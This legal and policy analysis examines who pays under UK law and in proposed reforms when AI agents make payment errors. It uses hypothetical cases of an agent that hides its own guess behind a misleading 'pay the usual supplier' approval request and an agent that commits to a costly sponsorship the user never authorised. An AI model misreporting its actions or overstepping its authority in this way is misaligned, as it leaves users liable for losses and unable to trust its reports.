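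*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that users already bear almost all of the burden of oversight but lack the tools to do it well. Companies tell them to check the agent's work, but the record is long, technical and produced faster than anyone can read it. Relying on automation also weakens the skills that checking requires. If this is right, making users pay for what they miss will not produce much more checking, because many of them cannot do better.

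### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a reason to be suspicious when everyone blames the person who pressed the button. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a critical part of the system, so operators had to infer it from the level in another tank. That tank stayed full, and they shut off pumps that were still needed. Their actions made the accident worse, and newspapers blamed human error. A user who approves "pay the usual supplier" is in a similar position, because they also take the last step based on a display that somebody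 else designed.

People sometimes blame the machine rather than its operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients a dose while its display indicated that it had not, so technicians gave them more. Most people blamed the software. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had identified the fault, and that the technicians could learn of it only from patients who felt pain. This suggests that users of AI agents will be treated more fairly if someone examines the agent's records before deciding who was careless.

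Elish was writing about public blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. A person in a moral crumple zone may also have been careless. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators found serious software failures, but questions also arose about whether the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Still, public blame can affect legal outcomes, because people who believe they were at fault may not use their rights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same mismatch in current liability rules, which expose the supervisor who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error.

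### Two proposals for AI agents

Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that courts should examine the record of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the goal but not this way of reaching it. For Yao, the critical question is whether the interface gave him a meaningful chance to verify the commitment before the agent made it.

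Yao compares such a user to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. If the agent could agree to large payments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation, the developer or the business deploying it may be liable. A user who knowingly gave it blanket authority to make contracts may share the fault. If the agent abandons the user's goal altogether, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

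The proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard would require a provider to get confirmation before high-risk actions, disclose sources and uncertainty, check regularly that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. In case 3, where the agent asked for approval without saying that it had guessed the payee, the duty to disclose uncertainty would help, but confirmation alone would not. Yao would also let courts draw conclusions against a provider that kept inadequate records, since otherwise the company with the most to hide would control the evidence. The framework is based on US law, and Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested it against court decisions and that users may get used to clicking through confirmations.

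*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) focuses on how to prove fault when the software made the immediate decision. Mukherjee and Chang would treat the goals built into an AI system as evidence of intent, its predictions and warnings as evidence of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of care. They would then use a diagram of causes to trace responsibility to developers, businesses that adapted or deployed the system, and users. A court would examine the system's design and behaviour to learn about the choices of the people behind it, without treating the system as a legal person.

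This approach suits case 3 well. The log entry about the guess is evidence that the risk was foreseeable, and a program that compared the log with the request might have been a cheap precaution. Mukherjee and Chang would even take the probability and size of the loss in Hand's formula from the system's own risk estimates where possible. Their suggestion that developers should answer for risks described in a model's training data is less convincing. A model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of nearly every known fraud, so almost nothing would count as unforeseeable. Analysing a system in this detail would also cost far more than £4,000, which makes the method more practical for regulators and large group claims than for one unpaid invoice.

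### Where the principles agree

The table shows who would bear the loss under each principle if nobody can recover the money from the fraudster or the unintended recipient.

| Principle | Case 1: a fraudster deceives the user | Case 2: a fraudster deceives the agent | Case 3: the request omits the agent's guess | Case 4: the agent sends a different payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | User | User if the request showed the account number, otherwise disputed | User if the request showed the account number, otherwise disputed | Agent provider or bank |
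| Cheapest avoider | User if a quick call would have exposed the fraud, otherwise payment firms | Agent provider or payment firms | Agent provider | Agent provider |
| Loss spreading | Payment firms | Agent provider or payment firms | Agent provider or payment firms | Agent provider or payment firms |
| Fault | Anyone who ignored clear warning signs, otherwise the user | Agent provider if it omitted a reasonable check, otherwise usually the user | Agent provider | Agent provider if it could reasonably have prevented the error |
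| Profit | Payment firms | Agent provider and payment firms | Agent provider | Agent provider |

The principles agree most in case 4, where the user approved the correct payment and had no practical way to stop the wrong one. They nearly agree in case 3, where only consent might leave the loss with the user. Consent is a better defence for the bank, which relied on the order, than for the provider, whose software wrote the misleading request. Under a similar rule, a principal does not authorise a legal agent's dishonesty.

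The principles conflict in Case 1. The fraudster deceived the user before the agent did anything, so the provider has the weakest connection to the loss. The choice is between the user, who could have called the supplier, and the payment firms, which can look for suspicious accounts and spread the cost.

Case 2 depends more on the facts. If the user has paid the supplier before, the provider could cheaply compare the new account number with the old one and warn about the change. If this is the first invoice, the provider has no earlier number to compare, and the bank's check of the payee's name may be the cheapest protection.

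## Who pays today when an AI agent's request misled the user

UK law already requires payment firms to refund the user in some versions of the £4,000 invoice example, but it may not in the version where the AI agent's own request is most clearly to blame. Payment firms normally reimburse almost all of the money when a fraudster deceives the user (case 1), but they may owe nothing when the agent guesses the payee and then asks to "pay the usual supplier" (case 3). The refund rules bind payment firms, and a company that supplies an AI agent usually isn't one, so the user has to bring an ordinary legal claim against it.

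### The four cases under present law

The table applies if the user is an individual, or a business small enough to be covered by the reimbursement requirement, and the £4,000 went by ordinary transfer between two UK accounts.

| Case | Did the user consent? | Did a person commit fraud? | Who has to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A fraudster deceives the user | Yes | Yes | The two payment firms, less up to £100 |
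| 2. A fraudster deceives the agent | Yes if the user confirmed the real account details with the bank, otherwise arguable | Yes | Payment firms, probably |
| 3. The request omits the agent's guess | As in case 2 | No | The user, unless the payment was unauthorised |
| 4. The agent sends a different payment | Probably not | No | The sending firm, probably |
| Deleted customer records | Payment law does not apply | Only if somebody planted a falsehood | The user, who may have a claim against the agent provider |

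The answer in Case 1 is settled, but it depends on how the money left the account. If the agent had paid by card or sent the money abroad, the reimbursement requirement would not apply. The user would have to rely on the card network's dispute rules or try to recover the money from the fraudster.

The agent provider has a good defence in case 1, because its software only repeated the bank details the user gave it. The user's claim is stronger if the agent had the supplier's earlier account number on file and didn't mention the change. After reimbursement, that claim would be worth at most £100 on a £4,000 loss, but around £15,000 on a £100,000 loss, because the scheme caps reimbursement.

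In case 2, a user who confirmed the real payee and account number in the bank's app probably authorised the payment and can probably claim under the reimbursement requirement. A user who approved only in the agent's window can argue that the payment was unauthorised. Both arguments lead to a refund, so the user may not need to know which is correct.

The small business in the RUSI commentary, which lets its agent pay invoices below £1,000 without asking, could be refused reimbursement if a fraudster deceived the agent. RUSI notes that the UK rules define an APP scam as one that deceives "a consumer" and do not explain what happens when the fraudster deceives software. A bank could accept that the owner had authorised the payment in advance, then refuse reimbursement because the fraudster had not deceived a person.

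The owner can reasonably reply that they believed their agent was paying genuine suppliers, and that the fraudster's dishonesty made that belief false. Someone who fools a company's bookkeeper has, in the ordinary sense, deceived the company. But the owner never saw this particular invoice and had no belief about it, so an ombudsman or a court could decide either way.

Lawyers do not describe such payments consistently. *Agentic payments*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, warns that deceptive instructions can make agents send "unauthorised payments", though it may not use the term in its statutory sense. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) suggests the payment may remain legally authorised even though the consumer exercised no meaningful judgement.

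Case 3 involves no fraudster, so the reimbursement requirement does not help the user. They must show either that the payment was unauthorised, which is difficult if they confirmed the stranger's details with the bank, or that someone other than the bank owes them the money.

The obvious person to ask for the £4,000 is the stranger who received it. English law generally requires people to return money paid to them by mistake, unless they have changed their position in good faith, for example by spending it on something they would not otherwise have bought. If the customer gave the wrong account number, Regulation 90 also requires the sending firm to make reasonable efforts to recover the payment. If those efforts fail and the customer asks in writing, the firm must provide the information it has that would help them claim repayment. Case 3 is easier than an ordinary scam in one respect, because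 the recipient has no plan to disappear.

Besides relying on the agreed procedure, the bank in case 4 may object that the user should not have given the agent access to the account. Ashurst, a law firm, points out that customers must take all reasonable steps to protect their security credentials to get refunds for unauthorised payments, and that bank terms often forbid sharing those credentials.

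A user who deliberately breaks the bank's rules can lose the whole refund, even without gross negligence. Somebody who types a banking password into an agent has shared it deliberately, although they might argue that they were using a normal feature of a product and didn't know it broke the bank's rules. An agent that connects to the account without receiving the password avoids this problem.

The legal position is clearest if the agent provider is a payment initiation service provider. The bank must first refund an unauthorised payment, and a provider that was responsible must then compensate the bank. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, thinks such a provider remains responsible for what its AI systems do. The user in case 4 would therefore get the £4,000 back without having to prove where the account number changed.

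The business whose customer records were deleted has no automatic right to a refund, and it may owe money to others. If the records contained personal data, their accidental destruction can be a data breach under UK data protection law. The business must generally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and customers who suffer damage can claim compensation. The business may then seek a contribution from the agent provider if the provider was processing the records on the business's behalf and was partly to blame.

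### Suing the agent provider

The user's best claim against the agent provider is usually that it supplied a poor service. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to serve consumers with reasonable care and skill, and similar duties apply to contracts between businesses unless the contract validly excludes them. In case 3, the user would argue that a careful provider does not let its software record a guess and then describe the payee as the usual supplier. The provider might reply that it promised only a tool that could make mistakes, and told the user so.

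Providers' standard terms support that reply. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms made users responsible for "all Actions" that Claude performed for them and capped the company's liability at $100 or six months of the user's payments, whichever was greater. Under OpenAI's general terms from the same year, users should not treat output as "a sole source of truth". OpenAI's liability cap was also at least $100, but it counted 12 months of payments. A subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI, a small part of a £4,000 loss.

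The warning about output makes sense for an essay or a recipe, but less so for an approval request, which may contain the only account of the action the user gets before deciding.

UK consumer law limits these clauses, and OpenAI has separate terms for users in the UK and the European Economic Area. The limits depend on whether an AI agent is a service or "digital content", which the Consumer Rights Act defines as data produced and supplied in digital form. An agent that reasons on a company's servers and writes messages to its user has features of both. If it counts as a service, the provider cannot exclude its duty of care altogether or cap its liability below the price the consumer paid, so a cap equal to the subscription price could satisfy this rule. If it counts as digital content, the provider cannot restrict its liability for unsatisfactory quality at all.

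Even a cap that passes the specific rule must be fair. A term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. The Act's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a business performs badly. A clause that made the user responsible for every approved action, even one the provider's software had misdescribed, would be clearly open to challenge. The provider could respond that its subscription costs very little and that unlimited liability would raise the price considerably.

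How a provider presents its terms also matters. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises businesses that terms for AI agents must be "fair, not buried", and that overstating what a system can do may breach consumer protection rules. A provider that advertises that its agent can handle a user's bills would have difficulty relying on a buried clause telling the user to check everything.

A business user has weaker protection. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many exclusions in standard terms to be reasonable. In deciding whether they are, a court would consider factors such as the parties' bargaining power and whether either could have insured against the loss. But the Act may not apply if the contract is properly governed by Californian law, which American AI companies often choose. The owner of the deleted records might therefore have no UK statute to challenge the liability cap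 with.

Enforcing the claim is also difficult. The Financial Ombudsman Service deals mainly with regulated financial firms, so it normally cannot consider a complaint about a general-purpose AI company. Contract law still applies, but the user would have to go to court. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) therefore goes a little too far in describing consumers who follow poor financial advice from such tools as having no protection, recourse or redress. In England and Wales, a £4,000 claim would normally be a small claim, in which the loser rarely has to pay the winner's lawyers. A standard arbitration clause would not stop a consumer from bringing it, because the law treats such clauses as unfair for claims of up to £5,000.

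Some users could claim from their credit card company instead. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes the card issuer liable alongside the supplier for a breach of contract if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The customer can claim losses above the purchase price. A consumer who paid £200 by credit card for a year's use of an agent might recover the £4,000 from the card issuer, and the ombudsman does cover card issuers. The consumer would still have to prove that the agent provider broke its contract, and somebody who paid £18 a month would not meet the £100 minimum.

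### What a signed approval proves

Resolving these disputes requires evidence of what the user approved. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a banking conference where speakers discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated to software. A bank may see what the agent spent without knowing what the customer allowed. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, worries that a dishonest customer could plausibly blame the agent for a payment and demand a refund.

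Google's Agent Payments Protocol, released in September 2025, addresses this with signed records called mandates. When the user is present, the merchant signs the contents and price of a shopping basket, and the user checks and signs them too. The digital signature is tied to the exact contents, so a later change to the price or the merchant would show up as a mismatch. If the user will be absent, they sign an "intent mandate" beforehand that sets conditions the agent must follow. A separate payment mandate can show the card network and the bank that an AI agent was involved.

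These signatures would help in case 4. If the user signed an order for the supplier's account and the bank received an order for a different account, the two records would not match. The user could prove the mismatch without access to the agent provider's private logs, as long as the user or an independent party had kept the signed record.

In case 3, however, a signed record could make the user's position worse. With the stranger's name and the user's genuine signature on it, the record would be good evidence of consent, but it would not show that the agent had failed to find the usual supplier and had guessed. Case 2 has a similar problem. The signature proves which words and figures the user approved, but a mandate based on a fraudster's invoice looks the same as one based on a real invoice.

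In the 2025 version of the protocol, the shopping agent writes the intent mandate's description of what the user wants, and the user confirms it. If the agent has misunderstood the request and the user doesn't notice, the signed record will contain the misunderstanding. A court could reasonably treat the signature as strong evidence that no outsider interfered, but as much weaker evidence of what the user wanted in a dispute with the company whose software wrote the description.

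Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, replace the customer's card number with a digital token issued for a particular agent and let the customer limit the agent's spending. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which followed in October 2025, lets an agent sign its messages so that merchants can distinguish it from a malicious program. The signature identifies the agent but doesn't prevent it from misleading its own user.

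The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that all four global card schemes have launched frameworks for agents, but that only 41% of respondents have high confidence in the liability frameworks. Merchants must decide which systems to support before the industry has agreed on common standards. According to techUK, a technology trade association, Mastercard has chosen the UK for the first European launch of its agent payment tools.

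Under the card networks' ordinary dispute rules, a bank can usually try to reverse a card payment on grounds such as fraud, non-delivery or goods that do not match their description. None of these clearly fits a purchase where the user approved a misleading summary and the merchant delivered exactly what the agent ordered. A network can add new grounds for disputes between its member banks and merchants, but it cannot remove a UK customer's statutory right to a refund for an unauthorised payment.

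Signed records might still change how that right works in practice. If a bank's terms made a signed mandate the agreed form of consent, the bank could prove consent more easily, and a user who had signed a misleading mandate would find it harder to deny having consented. Freshfields suggests a use that would help the user more. Payment firms could receive the user's original instruction, along with the agent's identity and transaction history, and use them in fraud checks before the money leaves.

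### Product liability in the EU and a Californian defence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is less promising than it looks. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects without proof of negligence. Manufacturers cannot avoid this liability through contract terms. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which will include many new AI agents.

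But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, mainly injury, property damage and the destruction or corruption of data. Purely financial losses do not qualify, which rules out the £4,000 payment. Lost data qualifies only if its owner did not use it for professional purposes, so the business with the deleted customer records cannot claim either. If the same faulty agent had deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of restoring them.

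The directive is not law in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still applies. It is unclear whether that Act's definition of a product includes software supplied over the internet, and the Act excludes damage to business property. A private user whose photographs were deleted may have a stronger claim under the Consumer Rights Act, which provides a remedy when digital content damages a consumer's other digital content because the supplier failed to take reasonable care.

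In California, since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This matters to UK users whose contracts choose Californian law. In case 3, the provider could not escape liability just by arguing that the software chose the payee on its own.

The Californian law does not by itself make the provider pay, however. The user still has to prove that the provider owed them a duty, broke it and caused the loss. The provider can argue that it could not have foreseen the error or that the user was partly at fault for approving the payment. It could also rely on its liability cap if the cap is valid. The law applies to users too, so a business that lost a customer's records could not defend itself by arguing that its AI agent had acted alone.

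### Proposals for agent payments

The Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation consultation*, which closed on 6 October 2026, does not propose a liability rule for AI agents. In Question 15, the Treasury asks how the regulations need to adapt, giving authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments as examples. The government plans to make any changes through secondary legislation and may transfer detailed requirements to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) while keeping important consumer protections in statute.

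The government has committed to replacing the rules on strong customer authentication with more flexible ones from the FCA, because the current rules reduced fraud but made payments more cumbersome. This would make it easier for an agent to pay without interrupting its user. Oxford Law Blogs points out that a payment firm generally has to refund the customer if it should have applied this authentication and didn't, so the change could also weaken a useful protection. A new rule would need to specify what replaces that refund when no human confirms the payment.

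In March, the FCA's *Regulatory Priorities* (2026) included considering whether regulation must change to support agent payments. In July, the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) recommended that the regulator secure and adapt the boundary of what it regulates and "enable the foundations for agentic finance". The review drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers and found that one in five UK adults were already open to letting AI make decisions for them.

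After the Treasury's consultation closed, PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA planned a framework covering an agent's identity, its delegated authority, accountability and the execution of payments. Delegated authority matters most for misleading requests because it determines whether an instruction to "pay the usual supplier" permits a payment to anyone else.

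In November the FCA set out what it expects under the existing rules. Albu reports that regulated firms remain responsible for their AI systems even if another company built them. Firms should also work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and how the customer can get help when something goes wrong. O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, adds that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits. These expectations could help a customer argue that a regulated firm treated them unfairly, but they do not entitle the customer to £4,000.

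The FCA is also working with the regulators of competition, data protection and communications. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents, and a joint letter to ministers from the DRCF (2026) describes what the regulators expect of companies launching them. Involving several regulators makes sense because the same agent can pay bills and delete personal data.

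The Financial Services AI Adoption Plan goes further than the consultation. It recommends a "trust framework" made up of legal rules and dispute procedures that assign responsibility, a standard way to identify agents, and common technical standards for authentication. It gives this work high priority but calls for industry to lead on the standards, with legislation where necessary. Industry is well placed to design a digital signature, but it is less clear that companies that might have to pay for losses should lead on deciding what the signature proves.

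#### Is the agent a tool?

According to Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026), Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked in a July speech whether an AI agent is really a tool, for whose actions the principal is always fully liable. He said that treating agents this way would remove arguments about the limits of their authority, but might lead users to restrict them in ways that hold back innovation.

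The tool theory would not settle all four cases. In case 4, the user could still deny having consented. In case 3, the theory would help the bank but not necessarily the agent provider, since people can sue the makers and suppliers of faulty tools. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks the main difficulty is working out whether the agent exceeded the authority the payer gave it, which has to happen before anyone can allocate the loss.

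In another analysis, Pinsent Masons expects new rules on both consent and liability, because it is currently unclear whether the consumer, the developer or another company should pay. The firm suggests authorisation in stages. For example, a user might let an agent pay known suppliers up to a limit but require separate approval for a new account number. That would deal with case 2 if the software reliably recognised the new number, but it may not help in case 3, where the agent has wrongly concluded, or at least tells the user, that the payee is the usual one.

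#### Banks, technology companies and consumers

The banking trade body UK Finance called liability for AI agents unclear in its *Response to call for views* (2025), but warned regulators against issuing guidance too soon. It preferred discussions with industry and a review of some payment regulations. Almost a year later, Liang reported in *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification* (2026) that the trade body wanted clearer rules on digital verification, since agents raise new questions about authorisation, delegation and liability. RUSI also mentions JPMorgan head Jamie Dimon's warning that customers should understand the risk of a "liability transfer" when they give outside agents access to their accounts.

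Banks have an interest in this argument because they would prefer the loss to fall on somebody else, but they also have a fair complaint. If a bank must refund a payment that an AI company's software misdescribed, the company may pay nothing unless the bank has a contract with it or a statutory right to recover the money. Freshfields considers contracts that would share this risk with agent developers. Large banks could probably negotiate some, but a bank won't have a contract with every developer whose agents its customers might use.

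AI companies have begun to make their own proposals. FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* (2026) presents a white paper by Meta and a coalition of financial companies on verification, authority and liability. The paper acknowledges that existing frameworks were not fully designed for software that plans and carries out purchases. That is a useful concession from an AI company, although Meta has a commercial interest in how the industry settles these issues.

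In the earlier dispute over scams, Which? wanted firms to be able to refuse a refund only if they had met their own obligations. Of the principles consumer groups have proposed, this is the most relevant to agents. Under it, a provider could not rely on the user's approval in case 3, because the provider's own request was misleading. Case 2 would be more open to dispute if the provider had checked the invoice properly and the user had ignored a clear warning.

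#### Extending reimbursement to deceived agents

Freshfields suggests that regulators might be able to use the reimbursement requirement as a model for allocating losses from fraud involving AI agents. The simplest version would extend the definition of an APP scam to include cases where a fraudster deceives software acting for a consumer. The small business in the RUSI commentary could then recover its money even if it had authorised the payment in advance and nobody had read the invoice.

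This change might not need a new Act of Parliament. Section 72 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 requires fraud or dishonesty but does not specify that the fraudster must deceive a human. The narrower wording comes from the regulator's own rules, so the regulator could probably widen it. Payment firms would want to know what precautions a customer must take when choosing and configuring an agent. The present standard of caution includes no duty to take such precautions.

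The extension would also make the sending and receiving firms split the cost, even if the agent provider could have stopped the fraud by comparing the new account number with the old one. Regulators could add a right to recover money from the provider, as the regulations already do for payment initiation services. Neither change would help in case 3 unless the scheme also dropped its requirement that a person acted dishonestly. The scheme would then cover ordinary mistakes as well as fraud.
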